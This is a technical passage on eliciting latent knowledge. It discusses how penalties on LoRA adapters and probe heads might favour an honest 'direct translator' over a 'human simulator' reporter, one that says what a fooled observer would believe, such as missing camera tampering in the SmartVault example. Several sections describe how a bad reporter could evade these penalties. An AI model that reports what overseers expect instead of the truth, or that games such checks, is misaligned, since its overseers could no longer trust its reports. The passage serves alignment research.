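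Successive checkpoints of one base model would suit a test of this, because their adapters have matrices of the same shape and developers can subtract one from another. The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, entirely different way of making predictions. It can phase in the new method gradually, by averaging a little of the new prediction into the old one, but the translator needs a complete second set of translations as soon as the new method has any weight. Adding a human simulator for the new part could incur a smaller penalty, and the reporter would then be honest about some of the predictor's knowledge and imitate people for the rest.

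### Computation time

A direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed, while a human simulator has to simulate a person's reasoning for every question. A penalty on running time should therefore favour the translator. The pseudocode times the reporter, although in practice developers would calculate the time from the reporter's design and input. Christiano and colleagues add the important condition that the reporter's weights must control how long it runs.

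A LoRA adapter in every layer doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the frozen model has read the scenario and developers then switch the adapter on for a question of 20 tokens. Each token passes through 32 layers containing 7.0 billion weights, so the network does about 140 billion multiplications before it produces the first word of an answer. That number doesn't depend on the values in A and B, so the penalty can't be used to select one adapter over another. The adapter can also use all of that frozen computation, which may well be enough to imitate a person's reasoning.

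If the reporter writes out its reasoning before it answers, its weights affect how many tokens it produces, so developers could penalize the length. But this penalty wouldn't limit what the network computes in a single pass.

A head is much better suited to a time penalty. A linear head on h₁₆ takes 4,096 multiplications. A larger head could have several layers and stop after any of them, and the penalty would count the layers it used. The layers below the head have to stay frozen, or training could move the head's work into them, where the penalty wouldn't count it.

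The counterexample again involves a very large predictor, with 10¹³ variables, where the translator might have to look at a great many of them to answer almost any question. A human simulator that could reason perfectly within the human model would need only a fixed amount of computation, so it would eventually be faster than the translator. But perfect reasoning is impossible in general. For example, an observer who sees an encrypted message can't work out the original text in any reasonable time. A human simulator therefore has to do the best it can, while a translator can reuse the predictor's work, and this advantage might grow with the predictor.

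Whether that helps depends on the training questions. They must be laborious for an observer but easy for anything that has kept track of events. For example, the diamond might be in one of three identical boxes that a machine swaps two hundred times in front of the camera. A person with a slow replay can reliably label the final position. A human simulator has to follow every swap, while a translator can read off the position that the predictor has been tracking. Questions about encrypted messages would not work, because the predictor could not read the messages either.

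Even then, a hybrid reporter could take the boxes' positions from the predictor and imitate a person on everything else, including whether to trust the camera. Translation has to be the most efficient way to save time, and Christiano and colleagues didn't know how to guarantee that. They were still much more hopeful about this case than about the others they had considered, and left the search for a suitable dataset open.

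They also thought a time penalty would be more plausible if people checked the reporter's answers for consistency across many scenarios. In their example, a harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, leads to a 49% chance of camera tampering and a 1% chance that the vault really stops the thief. The diamond then looks safe about half the time. People don't understand the memory trick and consider the two explanations equally unlikely, so a human simulator assigns them equal probability when the diamond looks safe. Over many scenarios, it reports tampering 25% of the time and a safe diamond 25% of the time, but both together only 0.5% of the time, whereas independent events would occur together about 6% of the time. A direct translator would report tampering 49% of the time, a safe diamond 1% of the time and both together 0.5% of the time, which is what independence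 predicts.

People could penalize the strange correlation. A bad reporter could hide it only by first computing where human expectations are wrong. This might not take much computation, since a model only somewhat better than the human one could find the errors.

### Use of late results

The predictor has to work out what happens in the vault before it can produce the footage, so a reporter that waits for the finished footage is suspicious. Christiano and colleagues propose letting the reporter choose which internal states to read and charging it for all the computation needed to produce them. For a head on a frozen transformer, the penalty could be

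number of frozen layers run + computation in the head

Without the second term, a reporter could read only the input and redo all the predictor's work itself.

Suppose a thief hides the empty pedestal behind a fake screen that later rips in view of the camera. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has also computed whether the screen rips, because that determines what a person will believe.

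Developers could penalize a reporter for using late states by attaching a head to every frozen layer and preferring the earliest one that answers well. A reporter with an adapter in every layer always runs the whole network, so the penalty has no effect on it. A reporter with adapters in only the last eight layers starts from a late state, which the penalty is supposed to discourage. A head that branches off early and has a few small layers of its own avoids both problems.

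The idea only partly carries over to language models. In the SmartVault, the footage is the predictor's output, so a human simulator can't use it until the predictor has computed it. When a language model reads a description of what a camera showed, the observations are in the input, so a human simulator can use them from h₀ onward and the penalty loses most of its advantage. The penalty should work better for questions about events the model has yet to predict.

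In the counterexample, a careful thief tampers with the camera so that it will keep showing the diamond, and will then take the diamond only if nobody can notice. At the moment of tampering, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that people will think the diamond is safe. A reporter under pressure to answer early can save time by stopping as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or people will think it is. This shortcut gives correct answers on the training scenarios, but here the reporter would say that the diamond is safe whether or not the thief goes on to take it.

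Several entries to the prize contest penalized the number of internal values a reporter reads. The Alignment Research Center found that the result depends on who chooses the values. If the reporter chooses them afresh for each question, the careful thief defeats this penalty as well, because predicting what people will believe may take fewer values than determining what is true. A linear head with a penalty on nonzero weights reads the same few values every time, but a predictor might store its knowledge as a list of statements in no fixed order, so a given fact has no fixed location. Giving each reporter a random selection of values doesn't solve the problem either. If imitation needs far fewer values than translation, almost any selection large enough for translation will also allow imitation.

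### Working with many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. To decide whether the diamond is in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, but those variables would mean something else in another predictor. A human simulator only has to find the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents the footage in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works well with.

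Nobody can count those predictors, so the pseudocode measures how easy it is to find one. Let L(θ) be the squared norm of a predictor's weights θ plus a penalty for answers that people find implausible when the reporter reads that predictor's states. Gradient descent starts from the real predictor θ and searches for an alternative θ′ with a lower L. The full penalty is

L(θ) − L(θ′) + ‖θ_reporter‖²

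With a human simulator, the search can discard most of the information in the predictor, so L(θ′) is low and the penalty is high. A direct translator depends on many details of the predictor, so the search can discard less. The plausibility check has to be strict, because otherwise a tiny predictor that always predicts that nothing happens at the vault would pass with either reporter.

Freezing gives this search a fixed starting point, but the search still takes a lot of compute because all eight billion of the alternative predictor's weights can change and the search has to be updated as the reporter trains. Developers who chose an adapter to avoid full fine-tuning would end up doing something similar anyway.

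Using existing models as the alternatives would take fewer resources but would probably be misleading. Shenoy and colleagues trained a single adapter to work across many fine-tuned copies of one model, and such copies presumably share most of their internal representations. A reporter that honestly translates those representations could therefore work with all the copies, and this test would penalize it for that. Adapters also make it harder for the test to separate honest reporters from those that imitate people, because an adapter that imitates people by using the base model's knowledge of them also depends on that particular network. The test then has to rely on the parts of the predictor that have nothing to do with people.

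A bad reporter can get around the penalty by storing a description of the real predictor. If the predictor it reads matches the description, it answers as a person would, and otherwise it outputs nonsense, so it works with exactly one predictor. Storing the description makes the reporter only slightly more complex if the predictor is simple to describe, as a simulation of atoms that all obey the same few laws might be. A language model with eight billion trained weights is much harder to describe, and a full description wouldn't fit in a small adapter.

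However, a full description may be unnecessary. The search looks for smaller predictors, so a reporter could defeat it by storing only the original predictor's size and outputting nonsense for anything smaller. A head or adapter doesn't receive the predictor's size as an input, so it would have to infer the size from the internal states, which seems harder.

Two contest entries tried to strengthen the penalty by also applying it to reporters that developers could easily convert to work with other predictors. The Alignment Research Center replied that a bad reporter could be scrambled so thoroughly that converting it would be as hard as building a new one. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a scrambled reporter in a small adapter, but a worst-case method has to allow for it.

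### Training several reporters

Since no single penalty is reliable, Christiano and colleagues recommend training many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. All the reporters do well on the training scenarios. If they later disagree, the most likely reason is that some are imitating people, so the reporter to trust is the one that reports a danger a person wouldn't have noticed. Developers can therefore experiment with penalties, because one that accidentally favours imitation ruins only one reporter.

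Majority voting among reporters would be a mistake. The Alignment Research Center considered selecting reporters that agree with one another and concluded that this helps only if some of them are already honest. If training tends to produce human simulators, they will mostly agree with each other and outvote any other reporters.

Developers also shouldn't reward reporters for disagreeing or for raising alarms, because an alarm would then no longer be evidence. The differences between reporters should come from how developers train them. Besides the penalties, Christiano and colleagues suggest varying the architecture, the optimization algorithm and the training data. Some reporters could learn from especially careful labels and others from scenarios designed to be hard for a human simulator.

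Small adapters make this practical. At two bytes per weight, twenty rank-16 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B take up 1.7 gigabytes, while twenty fully fine-tuned copies of the model would take up 321 gigabytes. Heads take even less compute to run, since any number of them can use the states from one pass of the frozen model. Activated adapters, unlike ordinary LoRA adapters, can at least share one cache of the scenario.

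The main drawback is false alarms. If each of twenty reporters wrongly reported tampering in 1% of safe scenarios, and their errors were independent, the vault would reject 18% of its safe plans. In practice the errors would probably overlap because all the adapters read the same base model, which means fewer false alarms but also less protection. If the base model makes it easy to predict what a person would say, training might lead every adapter to rely on that prediction.

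Another kind of alarm needs no reporter. By November 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had turned to this approach, described in its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The method looks for the usual reason that the predicted footage shows a diamond and flags any case where the footage looks the same for a different reason. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, 2025) tested detectors of this type on models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks, so for now they could add to a set of reporters but not replace it.

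## Measuring an adapter's complexity by rank, norm and stored bits

To penalize a low-rank adapter's complexity, developers can measure its number of trained weights, its rank, the size of the change it makes, the number of directions it actually uses, or its description length in bits. Which of two adapters is simpler can depend on the measure. The argument that a direct translator should be simpler than a human simulator is about description length, which is the hardest of these to compute.

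### What rank, parameter count and norm measure

Rank limits the number of directions in which an adapter can change each weight matrix, but not the detail in each direction. Even a rank-1 update to one of Llama 3.1 8B's query matrices takes 8,192 numbers to specify. Parameter count includes those numbers, but it counts a weight that training left near zero the same as one that training set precisely.

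The norm instead measures how far the weights have moved. Suppose a linear head has 4,096 weights, all zero except one with a value of 10. Its squared norm is 100, and it takes about 30 bits to describe, 12 for the position of the nonzero weight and the rest for its value. In a second head, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, with no pattern to the signs. Its squared norm is only about 41, but the signs alone take 4,096 bits. A norm penalty therefore favours the second head, even though its description is over a hundred times longer.

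The choice of complexity measure seems to matter in real training. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) trained networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Even when a network started at a perfect solution, training with a standard norm penalty or no penalty moved it to an approximation. A penalty on description length selected the perfect solutions. The squared norm in ARC's pseudocode is a standard norm penalty, so it may be a poor measure of complexity.

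### How many directions an adapter uses

An adapter's update BA can always be rewritten as a sum of at most r pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes along another with some strength σ. If one piece is much stronger than the others, the update behaves almost like a rank-1 update whatever its nominal rank. Effective rank is a way of counting only the pieces that matter. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, divide each strength by the total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and then compute

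effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four pieces of equal strength give an effective rank of 4. Strengths of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 2.2.

Sawada and Goyal trained adapters on the small open model Qwen2.5-0.5B, using a mixture of math problems, Czech–English translation and instructions in Hausa. They adapted only one MLP matrix in each layer. The adapters used a smaller share of their directions as the nominal rank grew.

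| Nominal rank | Effective rank | Share used |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 16 | 9.7 | 61% |
| 128 | 74 | 58% |
| 256 | 145 | 57% |
| 512 | 265 | 52% |
| 896 | 361 | 40% |

Reinforcement learning may use even fewer dimensions. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) measured an effective rank of 4.7 for adapters of rank 8 and 13.8 for adapters of rank 64. At ranks 128 and 256, the effective ranks were 9.7 and 18, or 8% and 7% of the nominal rank, but accuracy collapsed in both runs, so these figures are weak evidence about adapters that work.

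The exact figures depend on the definition. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) squares the strengths before taking shares, which gives 1.2 instead of 2.2 for the example above. It also uses the stable rank, the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength, which gives 1.03. A low effective rank also partly reflects the optimizer, not only how simple the task is. In the paper's tests on GPT-2 Small, updates from the standard optimizer AdamW had components in nearly every available direction but were concentrated in a few, while updates from a newer optimizer, Muon, were spread more widely.

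Effective rank is also a very poor guide to description length. Sawada and Goyal's comparison methods included TinyLoRA, which combines fixed random matrices with directions taken from the frozen weights and trains only the coefficients. In their version, a single trained number controlled the whole update. Anyone with the base model and the random seed could reconstruct the update from at most 32 bits at ordinary precision, yet its effective rank was 682. A rank-1 LoRA adapter on the same model has an effective rank of 1 in every matrix and can hold more than a million bits.

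Effective rank can't serve as a penalty at rank 1, because it equals 1 for every nonzero update. At higher ranks, penalizing it might do harm. Sawada and Goyal did the reverse and rewarded high effective rank. At nominal rank 896, their adapters fitted the training mixture slightly better and damaged the model's predictions on Wikipedia text considerably less. Limiting the norm of the update gave many of the same gains, so it isn't clear that effective rank itself was responsible.

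### Measuring storage with random text

The most direct measurement of how much an adapter can store comes from Tan, Du and Feng (2026), *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*. They trained adapters to memorize sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Neither the base model nor the other sequences help predict a random token, so if the adapted model can encode a training sequence in 300 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 404.

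They added up those savings over all the training sequences, counting a sequence's savings as zero if the model needed more than 704 bits for it. They took the largest total across several dataset sizes as the adapter's capacity. As a check, they scored 1,024 random sequences that the adapters had not been trained on, and savings on these stayed below a quarter of a bit per sequence.

Memorization takes a long time to level off, so they ran the main tests on a tiny 2.2-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia text. The results after 256,000 steps are below.

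| What they trained | Trained numbers | Bits stored per number |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, rank 5, MLP only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, rank 3, all matrices | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA, rank 1, all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention only | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Trained prompt vectors | 36,000 | 0.19 |

LoRA adapters store between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained number, somewhat less than full fine-tuning does. Higher-rank adapters store more bits per number, so total storage grows slightly faster than rank.

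Placement affects an adapter's storage nearly as much as size does. The MLP adapter stored 51% more per number than the attention adapter, although the two were almost equally large. The gap was wider on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where a rank-1 MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per number and a rank-3 attention adapter only 0.53. Attention adapters on that model were very sensitive to the learning rate, so better settings might narrow the gap. Tan and colleagues point out that an MLP adapter changes the current token's state directly, whereas an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier tokens. Attention adapters' lower storage is a reason to use them for a reporter, since it leaves less room for memorized answers, but Thinking Machines found that they also learn less well.

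On larger models, rank-1 adapters in all layers reached 2.53 bits per number on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.00 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and both figures were still rising when training stopped. Three models from the older Pythia family gave between 0.73 and 1.32. Part of the reason is that a pretrained model makes confident wrong guesses about random text. Qwen2.5-0.5B started at 1,068 bits per sequence, and only reductions below 704 counted as storage.

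Tan and colleagues also attached a rank-16 adapter to a copy of the tiny model with random weights. The adapter stored only 0.71 bits per number, against 2.80 on the model trained on Wikipedia. It stored less because the random model's output scores were so small that no token could get a probability above about 2%, however good the adapter was, and not because it needed the knowledge in the base model. When the researchers added one trained number that multiplied all the scores, storage on the random model rose to 3.23 bits per number, slightly more than the 2.96 on the Wikipedia model with the same addition.

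An adapter can store millions of bits without using anything the base model knows. Developers therefore can't determine from the number of stored bits whether an adapter translates the base model's knowledge or supplies its own, which is a problem for the proposal.

### What an adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model could store

Nobody in this literature has measured capacity on a model as large as Llama 3.1 8B, so the figures below are extrapolated from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Each figure is the number of trained weights multiplied by the bits per weight that Tan and colleagues found at the same rank. For rank 1, the range is 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight. For rank 16, it runs from a cautious 2.0 to the 3.4 found for the tiny model.

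| Adapter in all layers of Llama 3.1 8B | Trained numbers | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 2.6 million | 5.2 to 6.6 million bits (0.7 to 0.8 megabytes) |
| Rank 16 | 41.9 million | 84 to 143 million bits (10 to 18 megabytes) |

Tan and colleagues similarly estimate that a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model stores 80 million bits. They regard this as a lower bound because the adapter would store more with longer training.

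A memorized yes-or-no answer takes about one bit to store if the adapter can tell the scenarios apart. A rank-1 adapter could therefore hold roughly five million arbitrary answers, and people are unlikely to label that many SmartVault scenarios. Even a linear head with 4,097 weights can fit any pattern of answers to 4,097 scenarios, provided the base model's internal states for those scenarios aren't specially arranged. But developers could plausibly collect far more labels than that, and a head that still matched nearly all of them would have to use some general rule.

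### How much of the capacity training uses

Ordinary training uses very little of this space. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million weights on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to add three-digit numbers, using 2,000 training problems. They trained one version with supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers and another with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and rewards the correct ones. Both versions reached about 94% to 96% accuracy, up from 77%.

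One experiment estimated how much each adapter had stored about its particular training problems by comparing how well it compressed the answers to those problems with how well it compressed answers to new ones. The experiment also used adapters that had seen neither set to correct for differences in difficulty. Supervised fine-tuning had stored about 193 bits and GRPO about 57, in an adapter that could probably hold over four million. These figures leave out whatever the adapters learned about addition in general, so they are not the adapters' full description lengths.

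The methods differed more sharply when the researchers planted secrets in the training data, such as a random two-digit code for an invented user. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets and 60% of those in eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none, because it learns only from answers the model produces. The model never produced the right eight-digit number, and for a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the data, at most 10 of 1,536 sampled answers were correct.

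Training reporters by reinforcement learning probably wouldn't do much to prevent memorization on yes-or-no questions, because the model will sample both answers often and training can reinforce whichever one matches the label. Even in the addition task, training with GRPO made the model memorize some answers that it already produced often.

### How short a description can be

Capacity is about the most an adapter can hold, whereas a simplicity penalty needs the least that would do the job. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define this as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the frozen model:

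C(task at score s | θ) = the smallest length of any program P that scores at least s using θ

No algorithm can compute the exact length of the shortest program that works, but any working program gives an upper bound. Olmo3-32B, an open base model, reached 72.2% on grade-school math problems with a program of only 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph. None of the base models tested scored above 29.6% without help.

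The shortest programs consisted mainly of compressed prompts. Programs of medium length contained compressed training examples and used them to fine-tune the model again. LoRA weights gave the best results only among the longest programs. An adapter's file size can be far larger than its description length, because anyone with the base model, the training code and the data can reproduce the adapter exactly. If developers train a reporter with 42 million weights on 10,000 yes-or-no labels, 10,000 bits are enough to describe it to someone who already has the questions.

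Description length also depends on which model the developers freeze. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed a program of about five million bits to reach its best math score, while the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. Post-training had moved the rest of the information into the frozen weights. Its data included training examples for the same math test, which may explain part of the drop. For the same reason, a reporter attached to a finished assistant can look much simpler than one attached to a base model without being any more honest.

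### Guarantees for very short updates

A short description can give a mathematical guarantee about accuracy on new questions. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a standard version. If C is the number of bits in the description, m the number of training questions and δ the chance that the guarantee fails, then

error on new questions ≤ error on training questions + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

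With 10,000 labelled questions and δ at 5%, the added term stays below 10 percentage points only if the reporter is stored in fewer than about 270 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B, stored at 2 bits per weight, would need around 180 million labelled questions for the same guarantee.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) made such guarantees useful for a model with four billion parameters. They first trained an ordinary rank-64 adapter by reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate it. The TinyLoRA adapter had 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total. Finally, they rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the result.

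| Task | Description length |
|---|---|
| Programming | 3,426 bits |
| General knowledge | 3,710 bits |
| Mathematics | 7,726 bits |
| Database queries | 7,987 bits |

The programming and general-knowledge adapters are shorter because over 80% of their numbers rounded to the same value near zero, and repeated values compress well. Across the four tasks, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's measured accuracy. An ordinary rank-1 LoRA adapter on the same model gave no useful guarantee at any level of rounding.

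The method's formula counts only the length of the final description, so the search can range freely over rank-64 adapters as long as the version kept at the end is short. Developers could likewise try training a large reporter and compressing it afterwards, but if the large reporter imitates people, the compressed one presumably would too.

The guarantee covers only new questions of the same kind as the training questions. The SmartVault's trainers have left out every scenario that would fool a careful observer, so a short human simulator gets the same guarantee as a short direct translator. Zhu and colleagues can extend the guarantee to other kinds of questions, but only with correct labels for them.

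### A limit on bits and a preference for fewer

An adapter's size sets an upper limit on how much it can store. Suppose a direct translator takes 6,000 bits, a human simulator takes 9,000, and a table of memorized answers takes 10,000. A rank-1 adapter with room for five million bits can hold any of them, so the limit does not make training favor the translator. A limit of 7,000 bits would exclude the other two, but developers would have to know the sizes to choose it. If the human simulator were shorter than the translator, any limit that excluded the simulator would also exclude the translator.

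A preference instead compares the solutions that fit the data. In Wilson's polynomial example, allowing only low-order terms prevents overly complicated curves, but the model then can't fit data that really are complicated. Wilson instead allows terms up to the 15th order and adds a penalty that rises with the order. The model then fits a straight line to data that lie on one, and uses higher-order terms only when the data require them. For every problem and amount of data Wilson tested, this did at least as well as both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalized 15th-order one.

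In the same way, with a penalty on bits we could use a fairly large adapter and still favour a 6,000-bit reporter over a 9,000-bit one, without knowing either figure in advance. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that finding a bias toward simple models in a learning method doesn't explain why that bias should lead to good predictions. Similarly, a bias toward shorter reporters would favour the honest one only if it is the shorter one.

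### A penalty measured in bits

The penalty that would supply this preference is the two-part code, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe as the most direct form of the minimum description length principle. Training would minimize

bits to describe the adapter + bits to describe the labels, given the adapter's answers

If an adapter predicts every label with certainty, the label term is zero and the comparison depends only on the adapter's length. Both terms are in bits, so developers don't have to choose a weight like the λ in ARC's pseudocode.

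The formula can also be used to calculate how much label errors favour the human simulator. Suppose 1% of 10,000 labels are wrong, and the human simulator reproduces the mistakes. A direct translator that gives the truth a probability of 99% needs about 800 extra bits to account for the labels, so it has the lower total only if its own description is shorter than the human simulator's by more than that. With a million labels, the difference grows to about 80,000 bits. If people make systematic mistakes, collecting more labels of the same quality therefore increases the human simulator's advantage.

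Computing the adapter's length during training is the difficult part. The length in bits jumps as weights move between rounded values, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used an approximation called Bayesian-LoRA in their experiments. It learns the rank and numerical precision of each part of the adapter along with its weights, so it can use fewer bits where they contribute little. This is probably the closest existing tool to the penalty the proposal needs, though it can still miss much shorter descriptions of the same adapter.

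Another approach estimates description length from the training run. Developers train on a first batch of labels, record how many bits the model needs to encode the next batch, add that batch to the training set, and repeat. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimates the final model's description length as the area between the resulting loss curve and its final level. Yang, Shi and colleagues prove that, for a model that fits its training data almost perfectly, this area is on average an upper bound on one version of the trained weights' description length. In their experiments on image classifiers, it also correlated with the gap between training and test error, with coefficients above 0.9. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a similar measure to distinguish fine-tuning that draws out an existing ability from fine-tuning that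 teaches a new one.

This estimate is available only after training, so it's more useful for comparing reporters than for steering one. In a test where researchers know the truth, they could train one adapter on correct answers and another on what a fooled observer would say, include scenarios where the two differ, and compare the areas. That would give rough values for T(n) and H, the sizes of the translator and the human simulator, for a real model. The areas would measure how quickly ordinary training learns each reporter rather than the length of its shortest description, but learning speed may matter more for which reporter developers end up with.

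## Whether low rank makes training find simpler solutions

Rank limits what an adapter can represent, but this alone doesn't favour the shorter of two reporters that both fit within the limit. Training might still tend to find simpler solutions when the rank is low, which would give developers some of the effect of a simplicity penalty without adding one. Theory gives this idea some support. In experiments, low-rank adapters do tend to learn a compact change to the model, but the most compact change is sometimes not the one developers intended.

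### What the theory covers

Developers often train LoRA adapters with weight decay, which shrinks every trained weight slightly at each step. With plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding ARC's squared-norm penalty to the loss. Suppose one row of A and one column of B together change the frozen matrix with strength σ. This strength is the product of their lengths, so the sum of their squared lengths is at least 2σ, reached when both lengths are √σ.

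The penalty on the whole adapter therefore depends on the sum of the strengths. An update with strengths 2, 0, 0 and 0 has the same squared size as one with strengths 1, 1, 1 and 1, but its strengths add up to 2 instead of 4. Weight decay on A and B favours the first update, which puts all its change in one direction.

Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, use this to find where training can end. They assume that the best full fine-tuning solution, including the penalty, has a low rank r*, and that the adapter's rank is at least r*. They also assume that the loss rises steadily as low-rank updates move away from this solution, and that it doesn't curve too sharply. Within the region where this holds, training can settle only at the best solution or at a worse one that is large and uses the adapter's full rank. They call the worse outcome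 failing "loudly" because its size and poor accuracy would be easy to notice. They argue that LoRA will probably reach the best solution, which is small, because its update starts at zero.

Their experiments suggest that the low rank comes largely from the penalty. They fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with and without a penalty on the sum of the strengths. Without the penalty, the highest rank of any matrix's update was 749. With penalty weights of 0.005 and 0.1, it fell to 5 and 1. The assumption about the shape of the loss held in their estimates for ranks 8 to 32 but failed at rank 64.

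This result is about whether training succeeds, and it doesn't settle which reporter training finds. Without weight decay, the assumption about the loss rules out a second perfect solution in the same region, but ARC's problem is that two perfect solutions exist.

A low rank also leaves less room to fit noise. Arunan J (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, derives an error on new examples that grows in proportion to

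r × d / n

where r is the adapter's rank, d the width of the matrix and n the number of training examples. With a width of 4,096 and 10,000 examples, this is 3.3 at rank 8 and 26 at rank 64. The result assumes a single adapted matrix, bounded inputs and losses, a correct update of rank r* no higher than r, and a loss that is roughly quadratic around that update. It also assumes that training finds the best fit to the data with no further penalty.

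A penalty on the sum of the strengths can keep the error from growing with the adapter's rank. In a simulation where the correct update had rank 4, the unpenalized error rose from 0.33 at rank 4 to 1.83 at rank 32, while the penalized error stayed at 0.27. So a large adapter with the right penalty did at least as well as a small one. The proofs need some repair, though. Arunan J states a lower bound for every method that outputs a rank-r update, which would include the penalized method, but this bound contradicts the penalized method's result when r is larger than r*.

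The tests on real models are hard to interpret. When Arunan J trained RoBERTa-base on 500 examples, its validation loss was 0.27 at rank 32 and 0.64 at rank 128, where its accuracy fell to 65%. But all ranks used the same learning rate, which may have been too high for the largest adapter. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) cites another case, in which raising the rank from 16 to 32 lowered average accuracy on commonsense questions from 81.8% to 80.3%.

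Like the guarantee for short descriptions, the bound covers only new examples of the same kind as the training ones, so it can't separate a human simulator from a direct translator. To find out how rank affects which solution a model learns, researchers need training data that the model can fit in two ways and a test that shows which one it learned.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Subliminal learning provides such data. Researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and then ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune another copy of the model, the student, on the rest. The student is never given the instruction about cats. It can fit the lists by learning their digit patterns directly, but because the instruction shifted the teacher's choice of digits, it can also fit them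 by acquiring a preference for cats. Researchers can test for this preference by asking the student for its favourite animal.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that students picked up a teacher's preferences best at intermediate ranks. They trained the students on 10,000 lists, mainly using the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before training, students mentioned wolves in 9% of answers. After training with a teacher that loved wolves, they did so in 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The preference for cats peaked at rank 8 and the one for eagles at rank 64. Full fine-tuning didn't pass on the preferences. They concluded that the effect was a fragile artifact of LoRA. On these results, rank has no consistent relation to simplicity.

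Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* and attribute the peak to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for all ranks. Both teams set LoRA's scaling constant α equal to the rank. With that setting, low-rank adapters need a higher rate, so Nief and colleagues' lowest-rank students had barely changed. Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak, then removed it by tuning the rate separately at each rank. The preference was then strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as the rank rose to 256.

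When trained on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a fully fine-tuned student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time, and a rank-1 student did so 87% of the time. The rate also fell as rank increased for owls, dogs and dolphins.

Full fine-tuning could have produced the same weights as the rank-1 adapter, because it can change every weight freely. So the 3% can't be due to a lack of capacity. Training fit the lists in a different way, and restricting the rank made it much more likely to fit them through the preference. This is fairly direct evidence that restricting the rank affects which of the possible solutions training finds, as well as limiting which solutions are possible.

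### Weight penalties and more data

If low rank matters because it regularizes the student, other regularizers should have the same effect. Feng and colleagues tested two, an L2 and an L1 penalty, with 10,000 lists and large adapters, which had hardly acquired the preference. The L2 penalty shrinks every adapter weight by a fixed proportion after each training step. The L1 penalty moves every weight toward zero by a fixed amount, so small weights become zero.

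| Student | Penalty | Names cats | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 8 | None | 62% | 4.3 |
| Rank 128 | None | 0% | 36.6 |
| Rank 128 | L1 | 80% | 21.0 |
| Rank 128 | L2 | 78% | 1.4 |
| Rank 256 | L1 | 71% | 44.8 |
| Rank 256 | L2 | 79% | 1.6 |

These figures come from single training runs, and the effective rank uses a somewhat different formula from Sawada and Goyal's. The L2 penalty concentrated the update in about one direction, as one would expect from Kim and colleagues' argument. The L1 penalty didn't, yet training with it passed on the preference almost as well, so a low effective rank isn't necessary for passing it on. In the rank-128 student with an L1 penalty, however, the strongest direction in each matrix was enough on its own for 71% of answers to name cats.

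More data had the same effect. With 10,000 lists, only low-rank students acquired the preference, but with 500,000, students of every rank did, and so did fully fine-tuned ones. The extra training steps weren't the main reason. When Feng and colleagues repeated the same 10,000 lists for 40 passes, the high-rank students memorized them but still acquired less of the preference than they did from two passes over 25,800 different lists.

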